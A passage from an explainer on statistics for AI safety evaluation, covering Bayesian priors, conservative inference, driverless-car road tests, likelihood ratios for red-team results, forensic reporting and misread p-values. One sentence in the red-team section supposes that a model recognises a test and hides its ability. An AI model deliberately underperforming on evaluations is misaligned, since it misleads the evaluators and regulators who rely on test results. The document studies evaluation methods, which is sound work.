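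**A sceptical prior.** A regulator could presume that a model is dangerous, as a test does when its null hypothesis is "dangerous". With a Beta(4, 6) prior, 3 successes in 50 would bring the threshold probability below 5%, but 4 would not. A longer test can still clear a safe model, because 8 successes in 100 would bring the probability down to 0.4%. The drawback is that the resulting probability no longer represents anyone's actual belief. A regulator who thinks a model is probably safe but wants to be careful should require a lower probability before clearing it, rather than use a prior that presumes danger.

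A report could give the threshold probability for several priors, so the developer in the running example would write "between 0.09% and 7.5%". If the range is narrow, the prior hardly matters, while a wide range, such as 4% to 59% after 520 clean prompts, shows that the test has not settled the question, which is useful to know. Someone still has to choose which priors to include, because with every possible prior included, the threshold probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. A report could also leave the prior to the reader and give only a likelihood ratio.

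### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

Researchers in software reliability have a more systematic way to choose the range. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer.

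Suppose that, before the test of 520 prompts, an assessor is 90% confident that the model's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but has no view about how the probability is spread within or above that range. The developer wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A clean test favors low rates, so the most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate allowed. The other 10% must lie above 1 in 10,000. This prior puts it just above 1 in 1,000, because a clean test lowers the probability of such rates less than that of any others that make the claim false.

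Write g for the 1 in 10,000, b for the 1 in 1,000, c for the 90% and n for the number of clean prompts. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After 520 clean prompts, the posterior probability is 93.5%. The assessor started at 90%, so most of that confidence came from the prior. Reaching 95% takes 830 clean prompts, compared with about 3,000 for the frequentist test. An assessor who started at 10% would need about 5,700.

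The method makes the developer's assumptions easier to challenge, because a critic can dispute one sentence ("we were 90% confident that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000") instead of the shape of a prior distribution. The developer still has to support that sentence. Assessors of a reactor's shutdown software can cite its simple design, formal checks and the record of similar software. A developer has much less evidence for a claim about how often a large language model will do harm.

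Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to any number of stated beliefs and observed failures. An assessor can divide the possible failure rates into intervals and give a probability for each. As the intervals get narrower, the worst-case answer approaches the one from an ordinary, complete prior. They also distinguish robustness, which concerns how far apart the best and worst answers are, from conservatism, which concerns only whether the worst answer is acceptable.

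A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another, such as the expected failure rate, will be too optimistic. The result also depends on assuming that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can matter a lot.

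Conservative inference also works poorly for the running example. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the model's success rate is at most 5%. A pessimistic prior can place that 90% on a rate very close to zero, where four successes would be almost impossible. Observing four successes then nearly rules out that rate, and the worst-case threshold probability is practically 100%. If the assessor is also certain that the rate is at least 1%, the worst case falls to about 50%. With only one or two stated beliefs, the method is therefore much more useful for tests with no successes than for tests with several.

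### Road tests of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best-known application. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The frequentist calculation is the one for a clean run of prompts, with miles in place of prompts:

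n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

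In 2019, Zhao and colleagues repeated RAND's first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They imagined a company that aims to build a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. If an assessor is 90% confident before the road test that the company has succeeded, they found that 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car must drive 476 million miles without a death. A uniform prior gives RAND's answer to within one mile.

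The strong belief therefore replaces about 206 million miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be based on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. Engineers would have to judge whether that justifies 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement, because statistical analysis can't settle it. The method is also limited in that, with these beliefs, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is *more* than 100 times as safe as a human.

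Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one death would need 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles under a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion under the conservative analysis with 90% initial confidence. As with the four successes, the conservative figure is higher because a pessimist can place the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor allows, one death in a thousand trillion miles, and a single death is then very strong evidence against that rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra distance is needed to avoid hidden optimism. A critic could reply that nobody believes a car is that safe, so the extra miles guard against a prior that no assessor holds.

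Driving such distances has since become more feasible. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo now covers more than 4 million miles a week, so it could drive RAND's 275 million in about 16 months. This doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, because they were asking about proof before release and Waymo has already been carrying passengers. Their figure also assumes that nobody dies and that the car doesn't change during those miles.

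Waymo's public safety page gives crash rates with 95% confidence intervals. It reports no crashes causing serious or fatal injury in Atlanta, where about 1.2 would be expected from typical human drivers. Those drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. With a flat prior, the probability that Waymo's rate in Atlanta is worse than the human rate is also 30%, and with a Jeffreys prior it is about 12%. Waymo's record in other cities would lower either probability further for anyone who thinks the roads there are similar to Atlanta's.

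### Evidence from earlier models

AI developers face the same problem when they use an old model's results as a prior for a new one. In the earlier example, the predecessor failed all 25 tasks and the new model solved 9 of 50. Counting the old failures in full gives a threshold probability of 4.5%, and ignoring them gives 42%. A common compromise is to discount the old data, but somebody has to choose the discount. If each old failure counts as a fifth of a new one, the probability is 29%.

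The results suggest that the old failures should get little weight. If the two models had the same success rate, there would be a 2% chance of all nine successes coming from the newer one. Capabilities can also rise quickly between models, as the jump in METR's time horizons from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor suggests. A prior based on last year's model may therefore be out of date by the time a board reads it.

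*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes conservative Bayesian inference among its methods, accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Under this rule, each new version needs some road testing of its own.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an older version's record can contribute to the assessment of a newer one. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million A needed because the assessor had a strong direct belief about A but knows B only by comparison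 with A.

For dangerous capabilities, "no worse" means "no more capable", and developers generally train new models to be more capable. The assessor's confidence that a new model is no more capable than the old one might well be under 10%. In that case, with 90% initial confidence in the old model, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a worst-case probability of zero that the new model meets its limit, however many tests the two models have passed. The developer would need separate grounds for confidence in the new model before its test results could raise that probability under this method.

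## Likelihood ratios as a report without a prior

An evaluator can avoid the argument over priors by reporting only a likelihood ratio, which readers then combine with their own priors.

Richard Royall, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins University, gave the best-known defence of this approach in his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*. He separated three questions that people often confuse: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. In his view, a likelihood ratio answers only the first. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior, and deciding what to do requires both of these plus a judgement of how bad it would be to be wrong.

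Suppose the two hypotheses in the running example are that the model's success rate is 10% and that it is 20%. The likelihood ratio for 4 successes in 50 is

(0.1/0.2)⁴ × (0.9/0.8)⁴⁶ = 0.0625 × 225 ≈ 14

The four successes favour the higher rate by 16 to 1, but the 46 failures favour the lower one by 225 to 1, so overall the data favour 10% over 20% by about 14 to 1. To reach a belief, readers use Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

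posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An executive who had thought the two rates equally probable would now put the probability that the rate is 20% at about 7%. A colleague who had thought a rate of 20% ten times as probable as a rate of 10% would still put it at about 42%.

Royall suggested judging the size of a likelihood ratio by comparing it with draws from a bag that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Each ball is put back before the next draw, and each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of "only white". Three in a row give 8, which he called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. A ratio of 14 is slightly weaker evidence than four white balls in a row, which give 16.

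### The choice of hypotheses

The same 4 successes in 50 give very different ratios for other pairs of rates.

| Rates compared | Which rate the data favour |
|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 10%, by 112 to 1 |
| 10% and 20% | 10%, by 14 to 1 |
| 19% and 20% | 19%, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 2% and 20% | 2%, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% and 20% | 20%, by 9 to 1 |

A developer who wanted an impressive number could compare 10% with 25% instead of 20% and get a ratio eight times as large. In the last row, the data favor 20% over 1%, even though the score of 8% is closer to 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would hardly ever solve four tasks out of 50.

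None of these pairs matches the developer's undertaking, which was about any rate above 20%. That range has no single likelihood, because the probability of the data is different at 21%, 40% and 90%. To get one number, the evaluator has to average the likelihood over the range, and the weights in that average are a prior. Statisticians call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses Bayes factors to compare "no difference" with "some difference", so it has to specify how large a difference to expect if there is one.

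The next table compares "below 20%", spread evenly from 0 to 20%, with three versions of "above 20%".

| How the evaluator spreads "above 20%" | Bayes factor in favour of "below 20%" |
|---|---|
| All of it only just above 20% | 7.5 |
| Evenly from 20% to 30% | 31 |
| Evenly from 20% to 100% | about 250 |

A model with a true success rate of 70% would almost never succeed only 4 times in 50. Including such high rates therefore lowers the average likelihood for "above 20%" and makes the model look safer. A Bayes factor lets readers choose their own prior probability for each side of the threshold, but the evaluator has already chosen how to spread the probability within each side.

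A more cautious report would compare 10% with the 20% threshold. The likelihood falls steadily as the rate rises above 8%, so the data favour 10% over every rate of 20% or more by at least 14 to 1. This comparison needs no prior. The evaluator could also publish the whole likelihood curve, or the range of rates whose likelihood is at least an eighth of the maximum. Here that range is 2.4% to 18.1%, close to the confidence and credible intervals for the same data.

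In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Deborah Mayo objects to the rule that data support whichever hypothesis makes them more probable, because an evaluator can pick the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. For example, the hypothesis that the model was bound to solve exactly these four tasks and fail the other 46 gives the observed results a probability of one, so the results favour it over a 20% success rate by 18 million to 1. Someone who relies on likelihoods can answer that nobody would have believed this hypothesis beforehand, but that answer appeals to a prior.

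Frequentists want to know how often a large ratio would favour the wrong hypothesis. Mayo's *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes Pearson and Neyman, who wrote in 1930 that nobody can tell a small ratio from a large one without knowing how often such values occur when the tested hypothesis is true. If the two rates are fixed in advance, a model whose true rate is 20% has at most a one in 14 chance of producing a ratio of 14 or more in favour of 10%, by the same reasoning as for e-values. The actual chance is 1.8%, the p-value from earlier. Royall used such probabilities when planning studies, but Mayo would also count them as part of the evidence, as in the dispute over stopping rules.

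### What a clean red-team run is worth

Suppose again that a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs compares a harm rate p with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − p/2)ⁿ at the lower one, so it favours the lower rate by

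[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ to 1

The table gives the result for 520 prompts, and for a run with a single harmful answer.

| Rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

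A model with a 1% harm rate would average about five harmful answers in 520, so a clean run would be surprising, and even a run with one harmful answer would be evidence of a rate below 1%. A model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts would have a clean run 95% of the time, and a model half as harmful would have one 97% of the time, so a clean run barely helps to distinguish them. Even a model that never does harm would be favoured over the 1 in 10,000 model by only 1.05 to 1 after a clean run.

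Kaur also calculates how many prompts, all of them clean, it would take to reach a given ratio.

| Ratio in favour of half the rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but enough only for a ratio of 2 to 1 for harms that occur once in 1,000. If nobody can test more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot reach even 2 to 1 for rates below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks should not be dismissed altogether, but that for the rarest harms developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of writing more prompts.

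Skilled red-teamers may get more evidence from fewer attempts. If a whole red-team campaign elicits harmful behaviour from a dangerous model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀, a campaign that finds nothing favours "acceptable" by a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign gives 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If q₀ is 85%, it gives only 1.5 to 1, because the attack usually works on acceptable models too. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has completed one trial, and counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

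To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model already known to have the dangerous capability. If a campaign fails against the control too, its failure against the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them.

A small control experiment would leave the likelihood ratio very uncertain. Suppose nine of ten campaigns against the control succeed. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for q₁ runs from 56% to 99.7%, so with q₀ at 10%, the ratio from one failed campaign against the new model could be anywhere from 2 to 1 to more than 350 to 1. If the new model recognises the test and hides its ability, the result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Estimating q₀ is harder still, since testers would need a model they already know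 to be acceptable. Kaur's fallback is to put an upper limit on q₀, which gives a cautious ratio.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm, including the unit of testing, the exact counts, the correlation between related prompts, q₁, q₀ and the likelihood ratio. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gives an apparently exact figure of 4 prompts out of 328 that produced a harmful response, but because the testers drew five responses to each prompt, readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

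The template isn't free of priors either, since it requires the prior odds and the relative seriousness of the two possible mistakes, which together determine how large a ratio the developer needs. Kaur also concedes that the harm rates in the calculations are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates, and that adaptive testing might need fewer trials for rare harms than the formula implies.

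### Expert evidence in court

Forensic scientists have long left the prior to someone else. A DNA analyst can estimate how probable a match would be if a bloodstain came from the defendant and how probable it would be if the stain came from a stranger, but hasn't heard the witnesses or checked the alibi. In its 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) therefore tells experts to report the probability of their findings under each side's account, and never the probability that either account is true.

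ENFSI drew up the guideline for nearly sixty laboratories. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had worked this way since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). In North America, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM, 2025) has its own guidelines for reporting likelihood ratios.

An ENFSI rule partly answers Mayo's objection. Experts should settle the competing accounts before they examine anything, and should not choose them to maximise the ratio. In one of ENFSI's examples, the prosecution alleges that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window. The expert expects many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Switching then to the narrower question of whether the two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because finding so little glass is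 also evidence about whether the suspect kicked in the window. A developer who replaced 20% with 25% after seeing the score would break the same rule.

Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain these rules to lawyers in a guide, and add that whoever commissions the work should specify the competing accounts, in discussion with the expert if necessary. For an AI evaluation, that would usually be the regulator or the board.

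They also describe a burglary in which the expert gives two likelihood ratios from DNA evidence for the same suspect. The ratio is more than a billion to one for the claim that blood on the broken window frame came from him. DNA on a hammer's handle gives a ratio of only about 400 to one for the claim that he handled the hammer, because somebody else could have carried his DNA there on a glove. Similarly, a dangerous-capability test may provide strong evidence about a model's success rate on the test's tasks but much weaker evidence about whether the model would help a novice make a weapon.

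Experts may give the ratio in words, but the words vary between fields. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a ratio from 10 to 100 is "moderate support". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* uses a convention from Harold Jeffreys in which anything over 10 is strong evidence. The ratio of 14 in the running example would be moderate on the first scale and strong on the second, so a report that uses such words should always give the number too.

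### Whose ratio is it?

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), both statisticians at NIST, dispute the idea that an expert can report a likelihood ratio free of personal judgement. They point out that Bayesian decision theory describes how a person should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio, and does not justify jurors multiplying their prior odds by an expert's ratio.

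Part of their argument is the problem of "above 20%" in a more general form. "Somebody else left the bloodstain" covers many possible people, so the expert has to average over them:

likelihood ratio = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ vⱼMⱼ

Here each L is the probability of the evidence under one scenario in which the defendant is guilty, each M is its probability under one scenario in which the defendant is innocent, and the ws and vs are the prior weights on the scenarios within each group. The expert doesn't know what weights a juror would choose.

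The expert also has to choose a statistical model. Lund and Iyer reanalyse a textbook case that compares the refractive index of glass from a window with that of fragments found on a suspect. Textbook treatments assume that measurements from a single window follow a normal distribution. Lund and Iyer tried many other distributions that also fitted a sample of 49 measurements from one window, and found that the choice of distribution could change the ratio substantially. They want experts to report the range of ratios from every model that meets a stated standard of plausibility, first under weak assumptions and then under stronger ones. According to NIST's announcement, they stop short of saying that courts should not use likelihood ratios.

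Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply that nobody recommends the substitution that Lund and Iyer criticize. They say the expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the ratio. According to Gittelson and colleagues, Morrison (2017) also regards Lund and Iyer's main argument as a straw man, while granting that some of their concerns are legitimate.

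Supporters of likelihood ratios disagree about what the number represents. Gittelson and colleagues hold that a ratio has no "true value" because it describes the expert's state of knowledge. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* instead treats the ratio as an estimate of a true but unknown value, rejects basing it on personal probabilities, and warns against reporting it without stating its precision.

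The running example is easier than most forensic cases, because anyone who accepts that the 50 tasks are independent will get a ratio of 14 to 1 for 10% against 20%. But if the tasks came in ten families of five, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the ratio would fall to roughly 2.4 to 1. In court, an opposing expert could expose the assumption of independence. Executives reading a model report seldom have such an expert, so the reply by Gittelson and colleagues is weaker for AI evaluation than for criminal trials. A developer's report should therefore give the ratio under each reasonable assumption about how the tasks are related.

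### Readers with no prior of their own

Lund and Iyer (2022) observe in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that many forensic texts explain how to calculate a ratio but few explain what the recipient should do with it. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger argues more generally that there is no good way to use likelihoods to guide belief or action without prior probabilities. Royall would agree that a ratio doesn't answer his second and third questions, but executives and regulators have to answer the third.

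Jurors hear the rest of the trial, but a company's board may know little about a new model except what its developers have reported, so asking the board for a prior may only send it back to those developers. Board members who lack a prior may also read "14 to 1" as the odds that the model is safe. That would be right only if they had considered rates of 10% and 20% equally probable beforehand and ruled out every other rate. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how lay people understand likelihood ratios, concludes that existing studies don't settle how experts should present them.

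The developer could make the board's task easier by working backwards. If the board wants the probability that the rate is 20% rather than 10% to be below 5% after the test, a ratio of 14 is enough as long as that probability was below 43% before the test. With the ratio of 2.4 for clustered tasks, it must have been below 11%. For 520 clean prompts, with harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the board's probability for the higher rate must already have been below about 6%, so the test adds very little. Most people would find it easier to say whether they were above or below 43% than to name an exact prior.

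An agency that assesses many models is better placed than a board to use a likelihood ratio, because it has past results to form a prior from, staff who can question the developer's assumptions, and the authority to fix the two hypotheses before testing starts. An insurer and a foreign regulator could then apply their own priors to the same ratio, which they couldn't easily do if the developer had published only a threshold probability. For a board without that expertise, the developer could print the ratio beside the threshold probabilities that follow from several stated priors. The board would still have to decide which prior was closest to its own view.

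## How non-specialists read these statements

The case for threshold probabilities assumes that readers understand them better than confidence intervals or p-values. Researchers have often tested how people read confidence intervals and p-values, but the best-known tests included no Bayesian statement for comparison.

### Six false statements about a confidence interval

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. Respondents read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements about this result as true or false. All six are false by the standard definition, because they make claims about where the true mean lies, and the 95% describes only the procedure used to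 compute the interval.

| Statement | First-year students who accepted it | Researchers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 38% |
| The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 86% |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with a probability of 95% | 58% | 59% |
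| We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeats, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 58% |

The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and the first-year students, who had never studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only three researchers rejected all six. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three on average and have a one in 64 chance of rejecting all six, so the researchers did about as well as if they had guessed. Those who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

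García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that a questionnaire with no true statements could produce this result by itself. They repeated the study with two extra statements that they considered correct, but one of these gave the true mean a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which is the disputed reading. Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents might have had a correct meaning in mind. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reply that nothing in the data supports this. The statement about being "95% confident" is the hardest to call an error, since a reader could take it to refer to the procedure.

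More than half of the researchers accepted the fourth statement, which would be true of a credible interval. If executives read every interval this way, they would read credible intervals correctly without training. This is only weak support for Bayesian reports, because nearly as many researchers accepted the last statement, which is wrong for either kind of interval, and Hoekstra and colleagues found no clear preference for Bayesian readings.

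### Misread p-values

In 1986, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it. On average, they accepted 2.5 of the statements as true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of this kind, with more than 15,000 participants. In one study that reused Oakes's questions, 80% of the people who taught statistical methods accepted at least one false statement, as did 90% of research psychologists and every psychology student. In *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference* (Lyu and colleagues, 2018), 99% of respondents made at least one error about p-values, and 93% made at least one about confidence intervals.

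One of the most common errors is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and Poole (2013) found a version of this error in a biostatistics textbook, which defined the p-value as "the probability of being wrong when asserting that a true difference exists". Lytsy and colleagues report a similar mistake in the answer key to a survey of doctors, which counted it as correct to say that the true value had a 95% likelihood of lying inside a confidence interval.

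The American Statistical Association published a statement in 2016 to correct such errors. It has six principles:

- A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
- It does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
- Nobody should base a scientific conclusion, or a business or policy decision, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
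- Proper inference requires full reporting and transparency.
- A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.
- By itself, it is not a good measure of evidence.

A company that released models whenever p fell below 0.05 would breach the third principle of the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, under which business decisions should not be based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. A companion paper by Sander Greenland and colleagues, published the same year, lists 25 misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and power.

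Confidence intervals prevent some mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues describe research in which 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In another study, published researchers compared two trials with similar results. Among those who saw intervals, 95% of the researchers who didn't mention significance correctly judged the results similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. A report that gives an interval should therefore avoid adding whether the result was significant.

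Lytsy and colleagues left out studies of lay people, so their review covers only students, researchers and professionals. Most of these people probably know more statistics than a typical board member. Board members may well understand these statements no better than they do, though Hoekstra and colleagues' results suggest board members might not do much worse.

### When a misreading matters

In the running example, the most common errors are nearly harmless, because the confidence interval and the p-value are very close to their Bayesian counterparts under a uniform prior. More generally, Greenland and Poole show that with suitable priors, half of a two-sided p-value is a lower limit on the probability that the true effect goes in the opposite direction from the estimate. A reader who takes this limit for the probability itself may therefore be too confident about the direction of the effect.

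The same errors do much more harm in other cases. In the earlier example, 900 of the regulator's 1,000 reports were about models at the threshold. An official who read p = 0.018 as a 1.8% chance that a model was at the threshold would be wrong by a factor of 20. Taking an interval from 0% to 0% literally after a clean run of prompts is also dangerous.

Many researchers also expect about 95% of repeat results to fall inside the original 95% interval, but Lytsy and colleagues put the true figure at about 83%. In the running example, with a uniform prior, a second batch of 50 tasks has about an 82% chance of giving a score inside the first interval of 2.2% to 19.2%. If the second score fell outside that interval, a board that expected 95% might wrongly conclude that the model had changed or that someone had made a mistake.

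Reading "not significant" as "no effect" is probably the most serious error for AI safety, because so many uplift studies have reported non-significant results. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 169 non-significant outcomes from 130 clinical trials, using uninformative priors, to estimate how often this reading is wrong in medicine. For 26 of the outcomes, the probability that the new treatment was better than the old one was above 90%. One trial in children and young adults with leukaemia had reported no significant difference in disease-free survival, but the reanalysis gave a 96% probability that the new treatment was better.

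They also found the opposite problem with a drug combination for bowel cancer that had significantly improved survival (p = 0.04). The probability that it helped at all was 98%, but the probability that it cut the death rate by at least a fifth was only 8%. An executive who learns only that a model gives "significant" uplift could similarly overestimate the danger.

Changing the kind of analysis often does not change the conclusion. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes how Yarnell and colleagues reanalysed 82 trials, calling a trial positive if a clinically important benefit was more likely than not. With sceptical priors, their conclusion matched the original for 73 trials. However, 78 of the 82 trials had originally been negative, and sceptical priors tend to keep negative trials negative. With an enthusiastic prior, 20 of the 78 became positive.

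Hoekstra and colleagues argue that readers should not treat a confidence interval as a credible interval, even when the numbers agree, because doing so skips the choice of a prior, which is an essential part of a Bayesian analysis. They also link misreadings to bad research practice. Researchers who think that a p-value simply measures the evidence so far see no harm in checking it repeatedly and stopping when it is low enough. When a developer does this, the regulator who relies on the result suffers the consequences.

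### Whether readers do better with Bayesian results

*Why Are There Not More Bayesian Clinical Trials?* (Struntz, 2023) summarises a survey of more than 300 researchers and clinicians. Most of the clinicians who answered the interpretation questions either misunderstood both the conventional and the Bayesian results or were unsure about them. After seeing correct interpretations of both, clinicians generally found the Bayesian results more useful. This supports the claim that Bayesian results answer the question readers have, but it doesn't show that readers understand them without help. The survey came from a working group that specialises in Bayesian methods, and this may have influenced how the group explained the results.

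In the other study, physicians understood traditional frequentist trials better than Bayesian ones and accepted both equally, according to the summary of a conference talk, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Intensivist Physicians' Knowledge and Attitudes About Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2023). The Bayesian trials could also add or drop treatments partway through, so the physicians may have had trouble with the design rather than the probabilities. They had probably also seen far more frequentist trials.

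Neither study tested executives, officials, jurors or the public. Efthimiou and colleagues favour probability statements but did not test any readers. They call for a trial randomly assigning clinicians and patients to different ways of presenting results. No such trial has been run with people who decide on AI releases, so it is plausible but unproven that they would understand threshold probabilities better.

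The evidence on Bayes factors and likelihood ratios is more discouraging. *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor and Researchers' Expectations* (Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro, 2022) surveyed 108 people, most of them found through publications on Bayesian testing. It described a drug trial with a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of an effect. Of the 35 psychology researchers, 22 agreed that an effect was therefore 20 times more probable than no effect, as did 23 of the 57 experts in methods or statistics. That would follow only if an effect and no effect had been equally probable before the trial.

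Fewer than one in five of the people invited completed the survey, so these proportions are rough. But Wong and colleagues found the same error in 13 of the 73 published psychology papers they examined. *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research* (Tendeiro et al., 2024) also reports signs of misconceptions in a sample of 167 articles. If people who publish on Bayes factors mistake them for odds on the hypotheses, a board would probably read "14 to 1" as the odds that a model is safe. Wong and colleagues suggest the error shows that researchers really want a posterior probability. Their survey therefore supports the view that readers want one, but it also shows that people commonly misread Bayesian results too.

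Counts may help readers combine a prior with new evidence. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (2015), a systematic review, covers five studies in which health professionals judged how likely a patient with a given test result was to have a disease. They were more accurate when they saw numbers of people than when they saw probabilities. A developer can also state the running example in counts. Of 51,000 models with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 1,000 would solve exactly 4 of 50 tasks, and about 16 of those would have a true success rate above 20%. This gives the same 1.6%, but also shows the reader the uniform prior.

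### How readers could misunderstand a threshold probability

Supporters of Bayesian reports often stress that people understand them naturally. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the biostatistician Frank Harrell says that researchers using Bayesian methods answer the question they care about, the chance that a treatment works given the data. *Bayesian vs. Frequentist Statements About Treatment Efficacy* (Harrell, 2017) presents the results of an invented trial in both Bayesian and frequentist terms. The trial compares blood pressure under treatments A and B and gives p = 0.02.

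Harrell gives frequentist and Bayesian versions of a statement comparing two treatments, A and B, for blood pressure. The *incorrect* frequentist version is that there is a 2% probability of no difference between the treatments. The *confusing* version is that the difference was statistically significant. The *correct* version is that there is evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, and that if it were true, 2% of exact repetitions of the study would give a more impressive result. The Bayesian version is that, assuming a stated prior, there is a 98.5% probability that B lowers blood pressure compared with A, and an 81% probability that it does so by more than 3 mmHg.

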